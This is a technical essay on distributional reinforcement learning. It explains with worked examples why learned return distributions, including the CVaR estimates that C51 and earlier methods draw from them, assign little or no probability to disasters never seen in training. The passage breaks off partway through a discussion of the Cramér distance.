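# Why learned return distributions put no probability on outcomes never observed

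## What a learned return distribution is, and how CVaR is read from it

Distributional reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict the probability of each possible result of a decision. Older methods predict only the average result. The field's textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023), describes the subject as the study of total reward as a probability distribution. The distribution matters to engineers who build machine controllers because two ways of acting can have the same average result but very different worst cases. A learned distribution ought to show that difference, but it is much less clear that it can show a disaster so rare that none happened during learning.

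In reinforcement learning an agent, which might be a game-playing program or the controller of a vehicle, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state $x$ and the agent takes an action $a$. A reward $R$ (a number) and a next state $X'$ follow, and chance may affect both. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions in each state, and that rule may itself involve chance. The return $Z$ is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

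$$Z = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return, while with $\gamma = 1$ it adds 10. A higher return is better.

For example, a vehicle might have two routes to its destination. The safe route always returns 8. The fast route returns 10 with probability 0.9999, but with probability 0.0001 the trip ends in disaster and returns −1,000. The fast route's mean return is $0.9999 \times 10 + 0.0001 \times (-1000) = 9.899$.

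The critic is the learned model that predicts the return of taking an action in a state. An ordinary critic outputs the mean return, written $Q(x,a)$, and for the fast route a perfect one would output 9.899. The mean would be the same if the route returned 9.899 every time or if it occasionally ended in disaster. A perfect distributional critic would output a probability of 0.9999 on the return 10 and 0.0001 on the return −1,000, from which one can still compute the mean. Real critics are usually neural networks, which have to represent the distribution with finitely many numbers. C51 learns probabilities for a fixed list of returns, while QR-DQN and IQN learn quantiles.

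### The distributional Bellman equation

A critic could learn by waiting for each trip to end and recording the total. Most do not wait. They exploit the fact that the return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state on. For averages this fact is Bellman's equation, $Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(X',A')]$, where $A'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out and worked with the random return itself:

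$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

The $D$ over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. We can sample the return for action $a$ in state $x$ by drawing a reward, a next state and the action taken there, then drawing a return from that pair's distribution, multiplying it by $\gamma$ and adding the reward. Randomness therefore enters through the reward, the transition and whatever happens afterwards.

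A two-state version of the fast route shows how a critic learns from this. From the start, the vehicle drives an ordinary road to a mountain pass and collects a reward of 4. At the pass it collects 6 with probability 0.9999 or −1,004 with probability 0.0001, and the trip ends. The return distribution at the pass is therefore the distribution of that last reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the distribution at the start is the same one shifted up by 4, so the possible returns are again 10 and −1,000.

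Suppose the critic initially predicts 0 for both states, and the first trip goes well. The training target for the pass is 6, the reward observed there. The target for the start is the reward of 4 plus the critic's current prediction for the pass, so 4 + 0 = 4, which is wrong. Once training has moved the prediction for the pass to 6, the target for the start becomes 10. Training the prediction for one state on the critic's own prediction for the next is called bootstrapping, which Bellemare and colleagues describe with an older phrase, to "learn a guess from a guess". The reward on the road to the pass is always 4, so the prediction for the start can include −1,000 only if the prediction for the pass already includes −1,004.

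It is not obvious that guesses built on guesses should end up right. For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues proved that they do, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and one applies the equation with the environment's true probabilities. Each application multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so any starting guess converges to the true return distribution. (The proof measures error by the Wasserstein distance, defined below. It fails for some other common measures, among them the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

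The guarantee gets weaker when the agent keeps changing its policy to pursue the highest mean. Their counterexample also has two states. The first leads only to the second, where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives $1+\epsilon$ or $-1+\epsilon$ with equal chance, for a small $\epsilon > 0$. The gamble is better on average, by $\epsilon$. But if the critic underestimates the gamble's returns by $2\epsilon$, the sure 0 looks better, and the prediction for the first state changes from a spread of roughly plus or minus 1 to a certain 0. An error of $2\epsilon$ in the second state has then become an error of 1 in the first. The means still converge in this setting, but the distributions may not, because two actions can have nearly equal means and quite different distributions. The two routes are a more lopsided example of this.

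Bellemare and colleagues stress that the spread of $Z$ represents randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about what the environment is like. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Variation due to chance, which more data does not remove, is commonly called aleatoric uncertainty. Ignorance due to limited data is called epistemic uncertainty, and a return distribution is not designed to measure it. If a critic puts all its probability on 10 for the fast route, that prediction doesn't show whether it was learned from five trips or five million.

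### Quantiles, distance and CVaR

The cumulative distribution function $F(z)$ gives the probability of a return of $z$ or less. For the fast route, $F(z)$ is 0 below −1,000, 0.0001 from −1,000 to just below 10, and 1 from 10 upward. The quantile at level $\tau$, written $F^{-1}(\tau)$, is the smallest $z$ for which $F(z)$ is at least $\tau$. The fast route's quantile is −1,000 for levels up to 0.0001 and 10 for higher levels.

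So the fast route's 1% quantile is 10. Risk managers in finance call such a quantile the value at risk. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that the largest loss can grow a great deal without changing it. If the loss from the disaster were a million instead of a thousand, the fast route's 1% quantile would still be 10.

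To compare two distributions, much of the theory uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the area between their cumulative curves or, equivalently, the average gap between their quantiles:

$$W_1(F,G) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(z)-G(z)|\,dz = \int_0^1 |F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)|\,du$$

This distance is the sum of each bit of probability times how far it must move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the true fast route into an imaginary one that returns 10 every time, a probability of 0.0001 must move 1,010, so the distance between them is 0.101. The distance between the true fast route and the safe route is about 2.1. By this measure, a model of the fast route that leaves out the disaster is rather good.

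Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For an agent, as *Return Capping* (2025) puts it, this is the expected return of the worst-performing share $\alpha$ of its trajectories. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, define it as an average of the lowest quantiles:

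$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and lowering $\alpha$ makes the measure more cautious.

A popular shortcut for computing CVaR is to average all the returns at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions but far off for the fast route at the 1% level. The quantile there is 10, which is also the highest possible return, so the shortcut averages everything and gives the plain mean, 9.899. Averaging only the returns strictly below 10 gives −1,000, which is no better. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example of the same failure. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who introduced CVaR, dealt with such cases in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

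The remedy is to count only part of an outcome's probability where the cut-off falls inside it. List the possible returns from worst to best as $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_n$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and let $z_k$ be the first return at which the running total of probability reaches $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\sum_{i<k} p_i z_i + \Big(\alpha - \sum_{i<k} p_i\Big) z_k\right]$$

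The sum covers the outcomes that lie wholly inside the worst fraction, and the last term takes the rest of that fraction from $z_k$. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely outcomes and a worst fraction of 5/12. The two worst outcomes count in full and the third worst counts half, so their weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

For the fast route the disaster counts in full, and returns of 10 fill up the rest:

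$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.0001 \times (-1000) + 0.0499 \times 10}{0.05} = 7.98$$

$$\text{CVaR}_{1\%} = \frac{0.0001 \times (-1000) + 0.0099 \times 10}{0.01} = -0.1$$

The safe route has a CVaR of 8 at every level. An agent that maximises the mean therefore takes the fast route, 9.899 against 8, and an agent that maximises the 1% CVaR should take the safe one, 8 against −0.1. At the 5% level the safe route is still ahead, but only by 0.02, so the choice of level matters a good deal. (In longer tasks there is a further complication. Ávila Pires and colleagues explain that the policy with the best CVaR may have to take account of the rewards already collected. With a single choice between two routes this does not arise.)

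The Wasserstein distance of 0.101 is small, but it still allows a large error in CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that CVaR is Lipschitz in this distance, so the distance between two distributions limits how far apart their CVaRs can be. The definition above shows that the gap can be as large as the distance divided by $\alpha$. At the 1% level, a distance of 0.101 allows a gap of 10.1. The disaster-free model reaches this maximum, since its CVaR is 10 and the true one is −0.1.

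Once a critic supplies the distribution, the agent can maximise CVaR instead of the mean, as *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. In engineering, *Every minute counts* (2026) applies this to wind farm power control, using a critic that learns quantiles and training a risk-averse policy on their CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of critic to plan spacecraft inspections, where a rare failed operation can outweigh many routine returns. It penalises the variance of the return instead of using CVaR, but also computes that variance from the learned quantiles.

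All of this depends on the distribution being right in its far tail. Sarykalin and colleagues say that CVaR gives an adequate picture of extreme losses if the estimates of those losses are correct. The figures of 7.98 and −0.1 come from the true probabilities, which an agent does not have. It has only the returns from its past trips. Suppose the vehicle has driven the fast route 5,000 times. The chance that it has met no disaster is $0.9999^{5000}$, or about 61%, and in that case every recorded return is 10. A critic that fits those returns puts all its probability on 10, so the CVaR computed from it is 10 at every level. The safe route's CVaR is still 8, so the cautious agent takes the fast route.

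## Before 2017: fitted curves, counted samples and the outcomes they miss

Long before C51, researchers wanted to know more about the return than its mean, so they calculated its variance, tracked its worst value, fitted curves to its distribution and stored samples of it. Each method would have had its own problem with the vehicle whose 5,000 recorded trips on the fast route all returned 10.

### Variance and the worst return so far

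Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived a formula for the variance of the return, which is its average squared distance from the mean. His derivation begins with an equation for the whole distribution, 35 years before the one that Bellemare and colleagues used. For a fixed policy, let $p_{xy}$ be the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$, $r_{xy}$ the reward on the way, and $F_x$ the cumulative distribution function of the return from $x$. Then

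$$F_x(z) = \sum_y p_{xy}\, F_y\!\left(\frac{z - r_{xy}}{\gamma}\right)$$

because the return from $x$ is at most $z$ exactly when the return from the next state is at most $(z - r_{xy})/\gamma$. Writing $v_x$ for the mean return and $V_x$ for its variance, Sobel obtained

$$V_x = \theta_x + \gamma^2 \sum_y p_{xy} V_y, \qquad \theta_x = \sum_y p_{xy}(r_{xy} + \gamma v_y)^2 - v_x^2$$

The term $\theta_x$ is the variance from the next step, and the sum is the variance from later steps. In his numerical example, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can either take a sure return of 3 or wait. Waiting carries no penalty and gives a 0.2 chance at each step of moving to a state worth 20. The return from waiting has a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 13.9.

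This formula takes the transition probabilities as inputs. The fast route's variance is about 102 with the true probabilities, but 0 if the disaster is left out.

Variance is a poor guide to disasters even when the probabilities are right. García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), object that it does not account for fat tails and that it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. For example, a third route that usually returns about 9.8 but returns about 1,020 once in 10,000 trips has the same mean and variance as the fast route. Variance is also awkward to minimise step by step, as Sobel showed with a counterexample. Two plans in it have zero variance from every state, yet a random first step followed by one plan has four times the variance of the same step followed by the other, because the variance now also depends on how far apart the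 mean returns after that step are.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, turned to the worst case instead. He introduced $\hat{Q}$-learning ("Q-hat learning"), a counterpart to Q-learning, which is a standard method for learning mean returns. In the form that García and Fernández give, its update after a reward $r$ and a next state $x'$ is

$$\hat{Q}(x,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(x,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(x',a')\Big)$$

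The estimate can only fall, so its initial value has to be high. Suppose it is 50 for both the start and the mountain pass on the fast route. One ordinary trip lowers the estimate for the pass to 6, and a second lowers the estimate for the start to 10, where it stays as long as nothing goes wrong. A disaster lowers the estimate for the pass to −1,004, and the next trip carries that loss back to the start, lowering its estimate to −1,000. Later good trips can't raise either estimate.

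Critics of this rule have mostly objected to its estimates after the first disaster, which are the same whether disaster strikes once in ten trips or once in a million. García and Fernández report that Gaskett found "extreme pessimism" when he tested the method in 2003 on a grid with a cliff. Before the first disaster, though, $\hat{Q}$-learning is no more pessimistic than a learner of means. It rates the fast route at 10 and the safe one at 8, because its worst case is the worst return met so far, not the worst possible. To predict a return lower than any in the data, a method needs a further assumption. For instance, in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues look for the worst return compatible with both the sample and prior knowledge of the environment, such as a limit on how abruptly it can change from one state to the next.

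### Fitting a curve or keeping the samples

A variance or a minimum isn't enough to compute CVaR, which depends on the whole lower tail of the return distribution. Tetsuro Morimura and his co-authors proposed two ways to learn this distribution, one that assumes a shape for it and one that stores samples from it.

Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a curve for every state and action. They tried the normal curve, the Laplace curve (which has a sharper peak and fatter tails) and a skewed Laplace curve whose two sides can fall off at different rates. After each step, their algorithm adjusts the curve towards a target, namely the next state's curve shrunk by $\gamma$ and shifted by the observed reward. For the normal curve, the update of the mean is the ordinary one. The update of the standard deviation $\sigma$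 depends on

$$\delta^2 + \gamma^2 \sigma'^2 - \sigma^2$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the target mean and the current one, and $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation at the next state. These are Sobel's two terms again, except that the agent learns them from samples and doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Any quantile then follows from a formula. For the normal curve it is the mean plus a fixed multiple of $\sigma$.

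They tested this on a grid of 18 squares next to a cliff. The agent received a reward of 12 for reaching the goal and a random penalty averaging 10 for walking off the edge. Three moves in ten went in a direction it had not chosen. The curve-fitting learners in the table below picked actions by the 10% quantile of the return. The figures are average results after 300,000 steps for one of the two kinds of penalty tested.

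| Learner | Mean return | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 12.75 | −13.58 |
| Heger's $\hat{Q}$-learning | −0.09 | −3.08 |
| Normal curve | 10.00 | 2.50 |
| Laplace curve | 13.06 | −19.56 |
| Skewed Laplace curve | 10.84 | 0.35 |

The learner that fitted a normal curve had a somewhat lower mean return but much better bad cases. $\hat{Q}$-learning avoided most of the falls but earned nothing. The Laplace learner used the same cautious quantile as the others, yet its bad cases were worse than plain Q-learning's, probably because a single surprising sample can move the centre of a Laplace curve only by a limited amount. Morimura and colleagues count this robustness to outliers as an advantage, and conclude that the right curve depends on the task. Robustness helps when the outlier is a faulty sensor reading, but it harms the agent when the outlier is a real and very costly fall.

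Every learner in that experiment had plenty of chances to fall. For an outcome that never occurred, the curve's shape has to supply the whole answer. Suppose that ordinary trips on the fast route vary a little, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A return of −1,000 is then 1,010 standard deviations below the mean. A fitted normal curve does give positive probability to returns that low, but it is about $10^{-221{,}515}$. A Laplace curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives about $10^{-621}$. The true figure is $10^{-4}$. No practical number of ordinary trips could show which curve is right out there, because none of them land anywhere near it. (Extreme value theory offers a more principled way to choose a curve for the tail alone.)

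The fitted curve also has a CVaR, but it depends on how much ordinary trips vary, which is unrelated to the disaster. At the 1% level, a normal curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a CVaR of about 7.3. That is below the safe route's 8, so a cautious agent would correctly avoid the fast route. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the CVaR would be about 8.7 and the agent would take the fast route.

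A fitted curve can give almost no probability even to an outcome that did occur. If one trip in the 5,000 had ended in disaster, the best-fitting normal curve would have a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 14.3, and it would still put the probability of a return of −1,000 or less at about $10^{-1088}$.

Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided choosing a shape. Their method keeps a list of sampled returns, called particles, for each state. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $r$, it picks a random particle from the list for $x$ and replaces it with $r$ plus $\gamma$ times a random particle from the list for $x'$. The estimated probability of a return of $z$ or less is the share of particles at or below $z$. The agent can estimate CVaR by averaging the particles at one end of the list. (In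 their own experiment they averaged the top end, to draw the agent towards a large reward at the far end of a chain of 14 states.)

If no disaster has occurred on the fast route, its list contains only tens once ordinary trips have replaced the initial values. The probability of −1,000 is then exactly zero, which is the same for practical purposes as the normal curve's $10^{-221{,}515}$.

Their accuracy result doesn't rule out this omission. It bounds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, and for 1,000 particles it allows an average gap of about 0.027. Leaving out the disaster creates a gap of only 0.0001. The method can also lose disasters it has already recorded. If each trip replaces one of 1,000 particles at the pass, then in the long run each particle is a separate draw from the distribution of the last reward, and the chance that none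 of them is a disaster is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The list would therefore usually contain no disaster, even if the vehicle had been through several.

### Why the best fit leaves out what the data leave out

These are not quirks of two early algorithms. Suppose we drop both the fixed curve and the limited list and allow any probabilities at all. The usual standard for a good fit is likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data actually collected. Say that outcome $i$ occurred $n_i$ times in $n$ independent trials, so that its observed frequency is $f_i = n_i/n$. A model that gives it probability $p_i$ has log-likelihood $\sum_i n_i \ln p_i$. The observed frequencies themselves beat this by

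$$n \sum_i f_i \ln \frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

which is $n$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $f_i$. The best-fitting distribution is therefore the observed frequencies, and an outcome that never occurred gets zero. The reason is easy to see: probability given to an absent outcome is probability taken away from the outcomes that did occur.

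For 5,000 trips without a disaster, a model with disaster probability $p$ has likelihood $(1-p)^{5000}$. This is 1 at $p = 0$ and 0.61 at the true value of 0.0001, so the data barely distinguish the two. Maximum likelihood still gives the wrong estimate, $p = 0$. A nonzero estimate requires a prior that adds some probability by assumption.

A critic that bootstraps fits targets built from its own predictions rather than whole returns. Suppose such a critic stores a separate distribution for each state and action in a table, and is trained on a fixed dataset to evaluate a fixed policy. Each recorded transition provides one target. Over many passes through the data, the distribution for a state and action settles on the mixture of its targets, weighted by how often each kind of transition occurs in the data.

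That is the distributional Bellman equation with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. These frequencies define an environment called the empirical model. Bellemare and colleagues' convergence proof holds for any such environment, so with $\gamma$ below 1 the critic converges to the empirical model's return distribution. (The exception is a state and action with no data, whose prediction keeps its initial value.) A transition that never occurred has probability zero in the empirical model, and so does every return that depends on it. Longer training brings the critic closer to the empirical model's distribution, even where it differs from the true one.

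### What counts as observed

This result concerns transitions, not totals, and the difference matters. A critic can predict a return that no trip ever produced.

Suppose the fast route has two smaller hazards instead of one large one. The road to the pass normally gives a reward of 4, but ice can reduce it to −496. The pass normally gives 6, but a rockfall can reduce it to −494. In 5,000 trips the vehicle hits ice five times and rocks five times, never both on one trip, so the worst recorded total is −490. A critic that learned only from recorded totals would assign zero probability to anything lower. A bootstrapping critic first learns that the pass gives −494 with probability 0.001, then combines this with the rewards on the road to the pass, one of which is −496, also with probability 0.001. With $\gamma = 1$, its distribution at the start therefore assigns a probability of $0.001 \times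 0.001 = 10^{-6}$ to a return of −990, which is about as bad as the original disaster.

The critic multiplies the two probabilities because it treats the pass as the same state whether or not there was ice on the way. If ice damages the brakes and the recorded state doesn't include their condition, the true probability of a double accident could be far higher than one in a million. The critic would then correctly assign some probability to a return of −990, but too little.

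Unlike a table that stores each road separately, a neural network can generalise between similar roads. If a vehicle has slid off one mountain road in the rain, the network may predict some probability of a slide on another wet mountain road with similar inputs, even though nobody has ever slid there. But thousands of safe trips on similar roads can also lower the predicted probability of a slide on the road where one happened. Which effect is stronger depends on which roads the network represents as similar.

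Adding up rewards can predict a catastrophe only if the bad rewards are somewhere in the data, and generalising can do so only if the data include a bad outcome in at least one state that resembles the new one. If no vehicle has ever left any road, neither mechanism can predict that outcome. An untrained or badly trained network may still output a very low return somewhere, but only by accident. An unsampled catastrophe in the strict sense is therefore one that depends on a kind of transition absent from all the data.

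In an older approach, Geibel and Wysotzki had an agent learn the probability of ending up in an error state. García and Fernández note that learning this probability step by step also requires visiting error states repeatedly, and they give helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples of such states.

### The rule of three, and records that do not survive

The clean trips are still worth something. Setting the chance of $n$ clean trips in a row, $(1-p)^n$, to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit:

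$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 trips the limit is 0.0006. If the true probability were higher, 5,000 trips would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

A critic's prediction of exactly zero does not convey this range. The fast route's 1% CVaR would be −50.6 with a disaster probability of 0.0006 and 10 with a probability of zero, and the clean record is compatible with both figures and everything in between. The vehicle would need about 150,000 trips without a disaster to bring the upper limit on that probability low enough for the fast route to beat the safe one at the 1% level. Even that calculation assumes a return of −1,000 for a disaster, which does not come from the data. The rule limits how often an unseen event happens but not how bad it is, and CVaR depends on both.

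The rule of three also assumes that trips are independent, that each carries the same risk, and that every trip leaves a record. The last assumption fails for the disasters that matter most. Suppose that each vehicle in a fleet keeps its log on board, and that a disaster destroys both the vehicle and the log. If the true probability of disaster is 0.001 per trip and 1,000 vehicles each attempt the fast route 5,000 times, about seven will finish. Each of the seven has a clean log of 5,000 trips, from which the rule gives an upper limit of 0.0006, below the true probability. Pooling the seven logs makes the error larger, because 35,000 clean trips give a limit below 0.0001.

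The calculation is wrong because it uses $(1-p)^n$ as the chance of finding a clean log. Among surviving logs that chance is 1 whatever $p$ is, so a clean log rules out no value of $p$. The same holds for a single vehicle that consults its own memory, since a working vehicle has a clean memory however dangerous the road is. An operator who also counts departures can use the 993 missing vehicles to estimate $p$ fairly accurately. But the logs don't include the number of departures, so a critic trained only on them can't make that estimate.

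A partial log can be more misleading than a missing one. Suppose the vehicle transmits its data after every step and the disaster at the pass cuts off the last transmission. The dataset then contains the drive to the pass, with its reward of 4, but not the −1,004 that followed. A bootstrapping critic can train on this fragment because it doesn't require complete trips. It adds the 4 to its current prediction for the pass, which comes entirely from vehicles that got through, so the fatal trip enters the training data as one more return of 10.

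## 2017: C51 and its fixed range of returns

Morimura and his colleagues either fixed the shape of the return distribution or kept a list of samples from it. In 2017 Bellemare and colleagues introduced C51, which instead fixes a list of 51 possible returns, called atoms, and trains a neural network to learn a probability for each. C51 can fail to represent a disaster in two ways. If the disaster has never happened, training pushes its probability towards zero. If it has happened but its return is below the lowest atom, C51 records it as a much milder outcome.

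### How C51 learns

The atoms are evenly spaced between a lowest return $V_{\min}$ and a highest return $V_{\max}$. With $N$ atoms,

$$z_i = V_{\min} + i\,\Delta z, \qquad \Delta z = \frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{N-1}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1$$

For Atari 2600 games, Bellemare and colleagues chose a range of −10 to 10 after preliminary experiments on five of the games. The atoms are then 0.4 apart, at −10, −9.6, −9.2 and so on up to 10. The safe route's 8 and the fast route's usual 10 both happen to be atoms.

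For each action in a state, the network outputs one number per atom, called a logit and written $\theta_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

C51 bootstraps from the critic's distribution at the next state. Given a recorded transition with reward $r$, it takes the distribution for the next action with the highest mean, multiplies every atom by $\gamma$ and adds $r$, so the probability on $z_j$ moves to the return $r + \gamma z_j$. These shifted returns rarely coincide with atoms, so C51 moves the probability back onto the atoms, a step called projection. It first clips each return to $[V_{\min}, V_{\max}]$. It then splits the probability of a return $y$ between the atoms on either side of it. The lower atom $z_i$ gets the share $(z_{i+1} - y)/\Delta z$ and the upper atom $z_{i+1}$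 gets $(y - z_i)/\Delta z$, so the nearer atom gets more.

Suppose the critic is certain of a return of 6 at the mountain pass, the reward on the way there is 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The target return at the start is $4 + 0.95 \times 6 = 9.7$. C51 puts 75% of the probability on 9.6 and 25% on 10, which keeps the mean at 9.7. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves that a version of C51 that stores its distributions in a table finds the policy with the highest mean return, provided that there is only one such policy and no target falls outside the range. This guarantee depends on preserving the mean, and would not hold if the projection moved all the probability to the nearest atom.

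Projection produces a target probability $m_i$ for each atom. The network then learns to match it by reducing the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \ln p_i$$

which is smallest when every $p_i$ equals $m_i$. This is the usual loss for sorting things into classes, and C51 in effect treats its atoms as 51 classes. Bellemare and colleagues' convergence proof used the Wasserstein distance, but a learner cannot minimise that distance from sampled transitions.

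On Atari, C51 used the network and training settings of DQN, a program from 2015 that predicts only mean returns. Like DQN, it chose the action with the highest mean, so the distribution was there to improve learning rather than to avoid risk. Across 57 games its average score was 701% of a human baseline, against 228% for DQN, and its median score was 178%, against 79%. (The first published average was 1010%. The difference came from a single game, Atlantis, in which some evaluation episodes had run past the usual 30-minute limit. The median didn't change.)

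C51 did particularly well in Venture and Private Eye, two games with few rewards. Bellemare and colleagues took this as a sign that return distributions are better at passing information about rare events back to earlier states. That may be true of events the agent has observed at least once, since each produces a target.

### What the softmax leaves on an unseen atom

Because a softmax never outputs exactly zero, C51 might seem to keep some probability in reserve for a disaster. To see where that remainder comes from, we can substitute the softmax into the loss, which gives

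$$L = \ln \sum_j e^{\theta_j} - \sum_i m_i \theta_i$$

and then differentiate with respect to one logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = p_k - m_k$$

Each update changes the logit by $\eta(m_k - p_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If atom $k$ never appears in the targets, $m_k$ is 0 and the logit falls by $\eta p_k$ at every update. These decreases get smaller as $p_k$ shrinks, so the probability keeps falling but never reaches zero.

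We can work out how fast it falls in a simple case. Suppose the critic stores its logits in a table, they all start out equal, and every target puts all its probability on 10. Then $1/p$ for an unseen atom grows by about $51\eta$ per update, so after $t$ updates each of the 50 unseen atoms has a probability of roughly $1/(51\eta t)$. With a step size of 0.1 and one update per trip, one pass through the 5,000 clean trips leaves about 0.00004 on each unseen atom, and ten passes leave about 0.000004.

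These remainders are large enough to affect the CVaR. At the 1% level, the fast route's CVaR would be 7.96 after one pass and 9.80 after ten, although neither the road nor the data have changed. The critic looks cautious early in training and loses its caution later. (One pass also lowers the safe route's CVaR, from 8 to about 6.35, so with equal training the fast route is still ahead.)

The size of a remainder also does not depend on how bad the return is. The gradient $p_k - m_k$ does not contain $z_k$, so in this example the atoms at −10 and 2 keep the same probability. Bellemare and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same gradient as the cross-entropy here, is insensitive to the values of its outcomes.

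In a neural network the remainders are less uniform, because states and actions share weights. The remainder at the pass also enters the targets for the start, shifted up by the reward of 4. How dangerous the fast route is affects this process only through whatever the network generalises from similar roads.

Other update rules remove the remaining probability faster. Rowland and colleagues proved convergence for a rule that replaces a fraction of the old distribution with the target, with the fraction gradually shrinking towards zero. They left open whether the cross-entropy version converges. If the fraction stayed at 0.1, which their proof doesn't cover, an atom absent from the targets would lose a tenth of its probability with each update, and 100 updates would divide it by nearly 40,000.

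Bellemare and colleagues' plot of their agent's predictions at one moment in Space Invaders shows the effect. At that moment, three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The critic gave a significant probability to a return of 0 for those three actions and much less for the safe ones. It was working as it should, since the agent had lost many games in training, so the targets contained that outcome. The plot leaves out returns below 0. According to the caption, these do not occur in Space Invaders and the agent gives them "virtually no probability".

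C51's prediction that returns in Space Invaders won't be negative is correct, because the game has no negative returns. But its updates would have been the same if a negative return, such as −10, were possible and the agent had not yet received one.

### When the disaster has happened but does not fit

Now suppose that one of the 5,000 trips on the fast route did end in disaster, with a return of −1,000. The data now contain the catastrophe, with a frequency of 0.0002. C51 can't store it, though, because its lowest atom is −10. The projection clips −1,000 to −10, and the 1% CVaR becomes

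$$\frac{0.0002 \times (-10) + 0.0098 \times 10}{0.01} = 9.6$$

Without clipping it would be

$$\frac{0.0002 \times (-1000) + 0.0098 \times 10}{0.01} = -10.2$$

The safe route's CVaR is 8. A cautious agent with the clipped critic therefore takes the fast route even though its records include the disaster. More data would not help, because the clipped 1% CVaR would fall below 8 only if disasters happened on more than one trip in 1,000. Without clipping, about one in 50,000 would be enough.

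Clipping also distorts the mean. If 9% of trips ended in disaster, the fast route's true mean would be about −81, but the clipped critic would estimate it at 8.2. Even an agent that maximizes only the mean return would keep taking the fast route. Rowland and colleagues' result that the mean is preserved doesn't apply, because it requires the targets to lie inside the range.

Bootstrapping makes the error larger. In the two-state version of the route, the critic clips the reward of −1,004 at the pass to −10. It then adds the reward of 4 to this stored −10 to compute the target for the start, so it predicts a return of −6 for the disaster from there. Discounting has a similar effect over longer distances. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other rewards, a loss of 1,000 that is 50 steps ahead has a discounted value of about −605. The critic discounts the clipped value instead and predicts about −6.

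Bellemare and colleagues were aware of the clipping and counted it as a feature. They describe the range as a setting that changes the learning problem by treating "all extremal returns" as equivalent, and give returns above $V_{\max}$ as their example. At the top of the range this is fairly harmless. An agent that is winning by a large margin rarely needs to know how large the margin is. At the bottom it makes a scratched door and a destroyed vehicle the same event. (Clipping the returns of DQN in a similar way made it worse in most games, which surprised them.)

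The narrow range suited Atari partly because DQN's training settings already clip individual rewards. Games score on very different scales, so DQN limits each reward to between −1 and 1, which allows the same training settings to be used for every game. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can then exceed 100 in magnitude. C51's range is narrower still, and eleven consecutive rewards of 1 give a return above its maximum.

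Reward clipping alone would hide the difference between the two routes. On the fast route, the rewards of 4 and 6 from a good trip would both become 1, for a return of 2. The rewards of 4 and −1,004 from a disastrous trip would become 1 and −1, for a return of 0. If the safe route gives its 8 as a single reward, its return would be 1. An agent that maximises the mean return would then prefer the fast route if fewer than half of the trips on it ended in disaster.

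### Why the theory barely registers the loss

Rowland and colleagues worked out what C51's projection does in terms of the Cramér distance. This is similar to the 1-Wasserstein distance, but it squares the gap between the two cumulative curves before adding it up:

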